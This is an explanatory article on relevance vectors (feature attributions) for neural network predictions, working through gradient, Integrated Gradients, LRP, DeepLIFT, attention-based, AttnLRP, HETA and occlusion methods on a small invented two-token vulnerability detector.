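# Relevance-vector explanations of neural network decisions

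## What is a relevance vector?

A relevance vector is a list of numbers that explains one prediction of a neural network. Each number belongs to one part of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a name in a program, and indicates how much that part counted for or against the network's output. The list is also commonly called a feature attribution. People usually view it as an overlay, with each part of the input coloured according to its number, instead of reading the numbers themselves.

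People want such lists because networks don't explain their answers. A network that inspects code for security flaws returns only a score, computed using many parameters that nobody can read as reasons. A relevance vector is an attempt to trace the score back to the code. The result depends on several choices, some of which come before any explanation method runs.

### From a program to a score

A trained classifier is a function that takes a vector x = (x1, ..., xd) of d numbers and outputs one score for each class, for instance "vulnerable" and "safe". Programs are text, so they must first be converted into numbers. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of the same name that uses a neural network to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The system collects the lines of a program that are related to a library function call and converts that snippet into a vector.

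The conversion works through tokens, the units of text or code that a model processes, such as a name, a bracket or an operator. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt VulDeePecker to explain its predictions. Their version cuts or pads every snippet to 50 tokens. It gives each token an embedding, a list of 200 numbers that represents the token inside the network, so each snippet reaches the network as 10,000 numbers.

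In VulDeePecker, a token is something a programmer would recognise. Current language models for code instead split text by how often strings of characters occur together. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of a call to a function named `factorial`, which one tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot makes no difference to the program but changes the tokens to `.` and ` factorial`. Long names are also split. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) points out that `getUserDetails` may become `get`, `User` and `Details`. An explanation method that assigns one value per token therefore has no value for `factorial` as a whole when the call is written without the space, because it gives one value to `.factor` and another to `ial`.

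Here, a feature is any part of the input that gets its own relevance value, such as one of the 10,000 numbers, one of the 50 tokens, or a whole line of code. The person who wants the explanation chooses the size of the features. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), for example, combines token values into one value per line to compare the result with the lines that contain the flaw.

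That person also has to pick the target score, the single output number that the explanation is about. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, worked with a network that forecasts three variables at once, and they had to compute a separate set of relevance values for each of the three. A classifier adds a further complication. Its last step is usually a softmax, which turns the raw class scores z1, ..., zn into probabilities:

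probability of class c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_n))

Either the raw score or the probability can serve as the target, and the two can give different results. Suppose a snippet gets a raw score of 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe", which makes the probability of "vulnerable" about 73%. If adding a token raises both raw scores by 2, the score for "vulnerable" goes from 1 to 3, so the token looks like strong evidence, but the probability stays at 73%.

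Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove the general version of this. Two networks can have identical probabilities around an input but very different slopes in their raw scores, so explanations of the raw scores differ even though the networks behave alike. For this reason, they mostly favour explaining the probability, except with methods that break down when the probability is close to its limit and hardly changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead preferred raw scores when they generated images typical of a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of rival classes fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), also takes the raw score as its standard target. Either score is a valid target, but a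 relevance vector is hard to interpret without knowing which one it explains.

### The definition

Warnecke and colleagues give the definition that later work on security systems can build on. Take an input vector x = (x1, ..., xd) and a network whose prediction is f(x) = y. An explanation method determines why the network selected y, and it delivers the answer as a vector

r = (r1, ..., rd)

in which r1 describes the relevance of x1 for the prediction f(x), r2 the relevance of x2, and so on. There are as many relevance values as there are input dimensions. For VulDeePecker that means 10,000 of them, which someone must then combine if the overlay is to have one colour per token.

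The definition calls y a label, but a label such as "vulnerable" cannot go up or down by degrees. The methods that Warnecke and colleagues go on to describe work with the target score, which is the number behind the label.

A feature with positive relevance counts towards the target, which is the output being explained, and a feature with negative relevance counts against it. If a detector has a single output for "vulnerable", a feature with negative relevance is evidence that the code is safe, and it may be the most informative feature in the snippet. The magnitude expresses how strongly the feature counts, and zero means that it does not count at all by the method's standard. Magnitudes are safest to compare within one vector, because values from different methods may not have the same unit.

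The vector r explains a single prediction. Warnecke and colleagues state that they do not try to decode a network's whole decision process, which they considered out of reach in 2019. The same token can receive a different value in another snippet, even one with the opposite sign, because its effect on the score depends on the tokens around it.

The definition also allows different procedures for computing r. White-box methods use the network's parameters and internal values, while black-box methods only feed the network altered inputs and record its outputs. Both return a vector of the same shape.

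### Explanation vectors

The idea of one vector per prediction is older than its use on deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues objected that the usual tools of the time ranked features for a whole data set at once, which they called an "ensemble view". To find which features mattered for a single case, they used the gradient, which gives the slope of the output for each feature at that input, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes by a tiny amount. For a two-class classifier that outputs a probability p(x) for the positive class, the explanation vector of an input x is the gradient of p at x. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability.

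Even in this early work, Baehrens and colleagues had to choose which quantity to take the slope of. For problems with many classes, they used the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature would weaken the prediction. This is the reverse of the two-class convention.

In their main application, which was in chemistry, they trained a statistical classifier (not a neural network) on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, and computed explanation vectors for another 4,512. Each compound entered the model as counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average slope, nine of ten groups that chemists already knew to be toxic came out near the top, and five groups known to counteract toxicity ranked at the very bottom. But one of the toxic groups, the epoxides,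 had a slope just below zero in steroids, whereas it had a positive slope in almost all other compounds that contained it. Chemists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983. The steroids are the best argument for explaining predictions one at a time, because a ranking for the whole model would have been wrong about the epoxide in every one of them.

Baehrens and colleagues also described where their method fails. They constructed three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a class of its own, so that only horizontal position determines the class. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, where its slope is zero, so every entry in the explanation vector is zero, including the one for the only feature that matters. Second derivatives can recover the horizontal axis in this case, but not a direction along it, and they do not help where the probability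 is completely flat.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The zeros at the peak are correct, because a small step from the centre leaves the probability almost unchanged. They look wrong only to someone who wanted to know what made the probability so high, which is a separate question. The word "relevance" in the definition covers both questions, so whether a feature counts as relevant depends on which one is meant. *Null importance* (2026), a statistical work, counts a feature as unimportant only relative to "a chosen criterion of relevance".

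For neural networks the two main criteria are sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how much the target score changes when a feature changes slightly. Contribution is the share of the score that a method credits to the feature. The difference is already there in the simplest possible model, a weighted sum:

f(x) = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ... + bd·xd

The sensitivity of f to the first feature is the feature's weight, b1, and the feature's contribution is b1·x1, its weight times its value. People have long treated each as the obvious measure of importance. Simonyan and colleagues motivated their gradient maps for images with such a weighted sum, and measured a pixel's importance by the size of its weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also began from linear models, but observed that practitioners who debug them look at the products of weights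 and values.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show with an example about money how far apart the two can lie. A linear model predicts a saver's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The saver has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far ahead, and anyone with a spare dollar should put it there. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000. The ranking has turned round although there is no doubt at all about how the model works. (Ancona and colleagues call the two readings "local" and "global" attribution. The terms invite confusion, since most authors use "global" for explanations of a whole model.)

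In a detector, a feature's sensitivity and contribution differ most when the feature is absent. Suppose a linear malware detector gives a weight of 4 to the permission to send text messages, and an app does not request that permission. The sensitivity is 4, because adding the permission would raise the score by 4. The contribution is 4 × 0 = 0, because the permission is absent. An analyst needs the contribution to explain why the detector flagged this app, while an attacker needs the sensitivity to work out what to avoid.

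In nonlinear networks, the two readings can be almost uncorrelated. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and compared explanation methods at 500 of its states. The correlation between sensitivities and contributions measured from a fixed zero ranged from −0.08 to 0.02, and reached at most 0.35 when they ignored the signs. Since the equations are known, they could also compute both quantities directly from them, without the network, and each group of methods matched the corresponding quantity. This is good evidence that the two groups measure different things, rather than the same thing with different amounts of noise. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) goes further and calls plain gradients unsuitable for explaining a feature's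 effect on an individual prediction, which is fair if "effect" means contribution.

### Baselines and the summation property

Measuring a feature's contribution to the score, unlike measuring the score's sensitivity to it, requires comparing the input with another in which the feature is missing or neutral. This reference input is called the baseline, x′. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and all-zero embeddings for text.

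In a linear model, a feature's contribution is then its weight times its distance from the baseline, b1·(x1 − x1′), which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes as the canonical definition. With a zero baseline, this becomes b1·x1. The choice of baseline can change which feature ranks first. If the saver in the example already held the $100,000 and wants to know only what the new $1,000 changed, the baseline is (100,000, 0). The contributions become $0 and $10,000, and the second investment again ranks first.

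Many methods that measure contribution aim for a constraint on the total:

r1 + r2 + ... + rd = f(x) − f(x′)

The relevance values add up to the target score minus the baseline score, which is called the summation property. Different authors also call it completeness, summation to delta, efficiency or local accuracy. The saver's figures satisfy it with either baseline: 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 − 0, and 0 + 10,000 = 115,000 − 105,000. Sensitivities do not have this property. The saver's sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, add up to 11.05, which does not describe the saver's capital.

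Sarpong and Commey regard the property as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It is useful for checking that the relevances add up, especially when the size of the score matters and not just the winning class, as with an insurance premium. But it is only one equation for d unknowns, so it fixes the total without determining how to divide it among the features. When features interact, there is more than one reasonable way to divide it.

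### A detector with two tokens

An invented detector with two features illustrates this. It checks a snippet for two tokens. The feature x1 is 1 if the first token is present and 0 if it is absent, and x2 is defined the same way for the second token. A higher score counts towards "vulnerable".

f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·x1

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here it works as a switch that turns on only when both tokens are present. There are four possible snippets:

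| x1 | x2 | 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | −2·x1 | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. With the empty snippet (0, 0) as the baseline, the summation property requires r1 + r2 = 1, which does not determine even the sign of r1.

The table supports either a positive or a negative relevance for x1. Adding the first token to an empty snippet lowers the score from 0 to −2, while adding it to a snippet that already contains the second token raises the score from 0 to 1. The four rows describe the detector's whole behaviour, so even the full table doesn't determine whether x1 counts for or against the score of 1. The definition of a relevance vector requires a number for x1 but doesn't specify which, so the number has to come from a method.

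## How is relevance computed from inside the network?

White-box methods compute that number from the network's own weights and internal values. Nearly all of them work in two passes. In the forward pass, the network processes the input from the first layer to the last, and the software stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts at the target score and returns to the input one layer at a time. The methods differ mainly in the rule they apply at each step of the backward pass. One round of both passes yields values for all features at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of features, as Ancona and colleagues note. VulDeePecker's 10,000 inputs therefore require no extra passes.

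For the snippet (1, 1), the sum inside the two-token detector's switch is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. It belongs to neither token, and much of the disagreement between the methods comes from how they treat it.

### Gradient and SmoothGrad

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient itself:

r_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The backward pass computes each feature's relevance with the chain rule. It multiplies the weights and slopes along each route from the feature to the score, then adds the products. The first token reaches the score by two routes. The route through the switch contributes 1·1·3 = 3, where the middle factor is the slope of an active ReLU, and the direct route contributes −2, so r1 = 1. The second token has only the route through the switch, so r2 = 3. The relevance vector is (1, 3), and both tokens appear to count towards "vulnerable".

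Simonyan and colleagues displayed absolute values of the gradient, which hide its sign. For the empty snippet, the switch is off and the gradient is (−2, 0). An overlay of absolute values would colour the first token strongly but would not show that adding it makes the code look safer.

Flat regions are another problem, as they were for Baehrens and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as a simple example. Its score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They argue that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must get a nonzero value. This requirement is fair for a measure of contribution but not for a measure of sensitivity.

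In deep networks the slopes can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which makes overlays look grainy. SmoothGrad, which *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* credits to Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added:

r_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f(x + noise_k)/∂x_i

Every copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so 50 copies take 50 times as much computation as one gradient. In the detector, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the switch on in about 92% of the copies, and the result is about (0.76, 2.76). Stronger noise turns the switch off more often. Once the standard deviation passes about 1.6, the first value becomes negative, so the user's choice of noise level can determine the sign.

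### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value turns a sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

r_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

According to Ancona and colleagues, the multiplication was originally meant to sharpen image overlays. It takes very little computation. In the detector, both inputs are 1, so the result is again (1, 3). As contributions from a zero baseline, these values should add up to 1, but they add up to 4.

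*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the method is a first-order Taylor approximation with zero as its baseline. It assumes that the network's slopes at x stay the same all the way back to zero. Slopes of 1 and 3 would put the empty snippet's score at 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Its actual score is 0, because the switch turns off on the way and the slopes change. This error of 3 equals the gap between 4 and 1.

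### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the changing slopes by measuring them along the whole way from the baseline to the input and taking the average. Their method, Integrated Gradients, uses the straight line between the two:

r_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

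r_i ≈ (x_i − x_i′) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, ..., m

The line from the empty snippet to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), and the switch turns on at α = 0.5. The gradient is (−2, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, 3) on the second half, so the average gradient is (−0.5, 1.5). Both features change by 1 along the line, so this average is also the relevance vector. Its entries add up to 1, as the summation property requires.

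The first token now counts against "vulnerable" because the switch is on for only half of the line, which gives the token 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. At the input itself, where the switch is on, the token gets 3 − 2 = 1.

The result also depends on the number of points. With 5 points, the switch is on at three of them, which gives (−0.2, 1.8) and a total of 1.6. With 101 points, the result is about (−0.49, 1.51), with a total of 1.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

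Their baseline for text, all-zero embeddings, is not a valid input. They justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so, in the limit, a zero embedding represents an unimportant word.

The straight line is itself a choice. If the path first adds the first token and then the second, the detector's values are (−2, 3), and in the opposite order they are (1, 0). Both add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman that such path methods are the only ones to meet four conditions:

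- The values depend only on the function, and not on how the network implements it.
- A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- A weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their relevance values.
- The values have the summation property.

They then identify the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They provide four other sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of methods. These proofs are a reason to use Integrated Gradients only if one wants the conditions they assume.

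A more practical argument is that relevance values helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a design flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical values although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then found that the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically.

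### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with a total instead of a slope. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a fixed amount of relevance and hand it back through the network so that every layer holds the same total:

f(x) = ... = Σ_k R_k (one layer) = Σ_i R_i (the layer before it) = ... = Σ_i r_i

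They call this a conservation law and say explicitly that it does not determine how the score is divided. As a counterexample, they divide a linear classifier's score among its features in proportion to the absolute value of each feature's term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no feature can count against a prediction.

The values therefore depend on a redistribution rule. In the basic rule, unit k passes its relevance R_k to its inputs in proportion to what each put into it:

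R_i←k = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives and passes the sum on to its inputs. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the unit's total input, its share of relevance has the opposite sign to the unit's relevance.

For the detector, with the bias counted as one of the inputs, the steps are:

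1. The output starts with a relevance equal to the score, 1.
2. The output is the sum of 3 from the switch and −2 from the first token. The switch receives 3 and the first token −2.
3. The relevance of 3 passes through the ReLU unchanged, because a ReLU has only one input.
4. The sum inside the switch consists of 1 from each token and −1 from the bias. Each token receives 3, and the bias receives −3.
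5. The first token's total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the second token's is 3.

The relevance vector is (1, 3), as with gradient times input. Relevance is conserved only if we include the bias, since 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. Bach and colleagues include it as an extra neuron that is always on. But an overlay has no place for a bias, so it shows only the two tokens' relevances, which add up to 4 instead of the output of 1.

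*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to enforce conservation strictly. One divides the bias's share equally among the inputs, and the other excludes the bias. Both give (−0.5, 1.5) in the detector. Readers of a report that mentions only "LRP" therefore can't tell even the sign of the first token's relevance.

The basic rule divides by the sum of a unit's inputs, and its fractions become enormous when that sum is close to zero. The epsilon variant adds a small number ε to the size of the divisor. Writing z_ik for a_i·w_ik and z_k for the whole sum including the bias:

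R_i←k = R_k · z_ik / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))

The added ε absorbs some relevance, especially where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains. A tiny ε makes no visible difference, but some researchers use large ones. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which studies images of tissue, sets ε to 1 in the fully connected layers. In the detector, where the sums are about 1, an ε of 1 would give relevances of (−0.25, 0.75). Any ε above 0.5 makes the first token's relevance negative.

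The alpha-beta variant handles positive and negative inputs separately and gives them different weights, which must add up to 1:

R_i←k = R_k · (α·z_ik⁺/z_k⁺ + β·z_ik⁻/z_k⁻), with α + β = 1

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive inputs receive relevance, and the detector's values are (0.5, 0.5). These add up to exactly 1 but don't reflect the weight of −2 on the first token. With α = 2 and β = −1, the values are (1, 2), and the bias takes −2. The tissue study used this rule in its convolutional layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere, so one overlay can result from several rules. All the variants need a single backward pass per target score.

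### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also hands relevance back layer by layer, but it divides the difference from a baseline score. It runs two forward passes, one with the input and one with the baseline, and records every unit's value in both. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit g with a ratio of differences:

multiplier = (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

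Here z is the unit's input sum for the snippet and z′ is its input sum for the baseline. The method then applies the chain rule as for gradients and multiplies each feature's result by x_i − x_i′.

In the detector, the sum inside the switch goes from −1 for the empty snippet to 1, while the switch's output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The first token gets 3·(1/2) − 2 = −0.5 and the second gets 3·(1/2) = 1.5. These values match those from Integrated Gradients, and computing them this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

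| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.76 | 3.53 | 1 forward, 1 backward per noisy copy |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward per point |
| LRP, basic rule (bias: −3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
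| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 (bias: −2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, zero baseline | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

### When the methods coincide

Some of the matches in the table hold for whole classes of networks. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP with a negligible ε equals gradient times input if all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. They show that LRP amounts to a chain rule that uses a unit's output divided by its input, g(z)/z, in place of its slope. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already derived this equivalence, provided the calculation includes the bias terms.

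Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the two methods also agree on the detector, which has a bias. But it is the safer assumption when nobody has documented how an implementation handles biases.

The equivalence does not hold for other nonlinear units. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful values on networks with sigmoids because relevance was concentrated on a few features.

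DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals LRP if the network has no biases and its nonlinear units output 0 for an input of 0. *Robust Explainability* describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input without giving conditions. The detector is a counterexample, because its bias alone accounts for the difference between (−0.5, 1.5) and (1, 3). Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT's values correlate highly with those of Integrated Gradients in practice. They recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation, except for networks that multiply features together, where it can lose the summation property.

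Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to DeepLIFT and LRP, which is that both can give different values for two networks that compute the same function. Take these two:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The objection matters to anyone who wants to explain the function. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output, because the two networks compute it differently. The objection doesn't apply to LRP on ReLU networks when the bias terms are included, since LRP then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function.

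### Attention weights as relevance

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to come with a relevance vector built in. In each layer, a transformer updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in information from other tokens. It computes a match score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' "values", which are vectors computed from their current representations:

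A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d), O = A·V

Q and K are the matrices whose products give the match scores, d is the length of their vectors, V holds the values, and A holds the attention weights. Each row of A has one weight per token, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Reading the last token's row requires no computation beyond the forward pass. Attention rollout, a refinement by Abnar and Zuidema, combines the weights of successive layers to trace them back to the input.

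An attention weight shows how much of a value goes into the average, but not how that value affects the output. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and their values are −2 and 4. The output is 0.5·(−2) + 0.5·4 = 1. Judged by attention, the tokens are equally relevant, but they contributed −1 and 2. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark evidence against an output. They also don't depend on the target score, so a classifier's attention weights are the same whether we're explaining the score for "vulnerable" or for "safe".

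Attention is also only one part of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 about older networks, in which a token can influence the output through the memory cell as well as attention. Achtibat and colleagues make it about transformers, citing findings that language models store factual knowledge in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Attention weights accurately record where a layer drew its information from, but not how that information affected the score.

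### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues extended LRP to transformers with AttnLRP. The standard LRP rules assume that a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with fixed weights. In attention, the weights depend on the input, so a rule must divide relevance between a weight and the value it multiplies.

AttnLRP divides a product's relevance equally among its factors. In the example with values −2 and 4, suppose the output of 1 has a relevance of 1. The two products receive −1 and 2, in proportion to their sizes. AttnLRP then splits each product's relevance between its attention weight and its value, so the first token's weight and value get −0.5 each, and the second token's get 1 each. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split by decomposing a product from a zero baseline, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance.

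The relevance that the weights hold must next pass through the softmax. For match scores s_i with attention weights p_i, the rule is:

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_j R(p_j))

In the example, the weights have relevances of −0.5 and 1, which add up to 0.5. If both match scores are 1, their relevances are −0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 0. The remaining 0.5 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax outputs 1/N even when all its N inputs are zero, so its output shouldn't be attributed entirely to its inputs. Earlier versions enforced strict conservation at this step, and Achtibat and colleagues report that most of them can become numerically unstable.

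However, the relevance assigned by the softmax rule depends on where zero lies, as it does with gradient times input. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so match scores of 0 and 0 produce the same attention weights as 1 and 1. Yet the rule assigns no relevance to either score when both are 0.

The remaining layers are simpler. Linear layers use the epsilon rule, and activation functions with one input pass relevance through unchanged. Normalization layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard spread. Replacing them with a linear approximation at the input would lose over 99% of the relevance to a bias term, so AttnLRP follows Ali and colleagues in treating the divisor as a constant.

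Ali and colleagues had also stopped relevance at the softmax, so only the values received any. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks as well. With AttnLRP, a token can receive relevance both for the information it passes on and for its part in directing attention.

In practice, AttnLRP also modifies the chain rule by replacing the slopes of certain operations, then runs one backward pass and multiplies the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to explain forecasts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP directly to the graph of operations that deep-learning software records for computing gradients. In Achtibat and colleagues' comparison, removing tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for every token, while the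 memory-saving version of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. AttnLRP also scored higher than gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in their own removal tests.

The backward pass produces relevance values for every layer. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, traces these values through the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Given the text "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", the model predicts "dogs". In the first layers, relevance lies on "cats", "dogs" and the marker that opens the text. The final "my" has the highest value, because the model builds its prediction at that position. In later layers, almost all the relevance is on that "my". An overlay of the input therefore needs the values from the first layer, because one drawn from a late layer would show little of where the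 answer came from.

Achtibat and colleagues used these intermediate values to find neurons behind a model's predictions. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and they traced this prediction to a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another one connected with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This is direct evidence that the neurons affect the output, but because they changed both at once, the experiment doesn't separate the two neurons' effects.

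### Second-order terms in HETA

All these methods work with slopes or ratios of differences. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. HETA is for language models that generate text one token at a time. It scores how much each earlier token i matters for the next token T:

relevance of i = M_i · (β·S_i + γ·I_i)

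- M_i is a gate. It combines attention weights with the size of the values, follows only paths that end at T, and adds up to 1 over all the tokens.
- S_i is the curvature term. It measures the size of the second derivatives of T's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding.
- I_i is the masking term. It measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move when token i is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

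The factors β and γ set the balance, and Pramanik and colleagues use 0.5 for both.

The detector can illustrate the arithmetic, although it isn't a language model. Let its score be the raw score for "vulnerable", with "safe" fixed at 0. The curvature terms are then about 0.20 and 1.77, and the masking terms are 0.11 and 1.01. With an equal gate of 0.5 for each token, HETA's values are about (0.08, 0.69). These values can't be negative because every quantity used to compute them is a magnitude, so HETA can rank tokens by influence but can't show whether a token counted for or against the output.

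Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, and so are the Integrated Gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1), although raising x1 to 2.1 would lift the score to 0.1. The example is only weak support for the curvature term, because the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero and the term would miss the feature too. The zero Integrated Gradients also satisfy the summation property, since the score is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Curvature helps where a slope passes through zero while the function bends, as at the centre of the middle cluster that Baehrens and colleagues described.

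Pramanik and colleagues want the second derivatives to capture interactions between tokens, and the definition in their appendix includes the derivatives that involve two tokens. But the estimator in their main text leaves those derivatives out, because it varies only one token's embedding and measures how the first derivatives with respect to that same embedding change.

HETA takes more computation than the other methods. The masking term needs a forward pass for each token and treats the network as a black box. A full table of second derivatives is far too large to compute, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate it from products with random vectors. By default, they use a simplified version in windows of 512 tokens. For the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, they computed the second-order terms only in the last six layers.

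## How is relevance computed from the network's answers alone?

Black-box methods compute the whole relevance vector from the network's outputs alone, so they work for any model, including one without gradients. HETA's masking term also uses only the outputs.

The two-token detector has only four possible snippets, with scores f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = −2, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. A snippet of 50 tokens has 2^50 versions, because each token can be kept or removed. The methods differ in which versions they try and how they combine the scores.

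### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls:

r_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same idea to words, and also looks for words whose removal improves the decision, to find errors.

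In the detector, removing the first token lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing the second lowers it from 1 to −2, so the relevance vector is (1, 3). The gradient gives the same values because the sum inside the switch falls from 1 to exactly 0 when one token is removed, so the slope at (1, 1) stays the same throughout the removal. The method needs one forward pass for the original input and one for each feature, or 51 for a VulDeePecker snippet.

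The values add up to 4 although the score is 1. Removing either token turns off the switch, so each gets credit for all 3 points that the switch adds.

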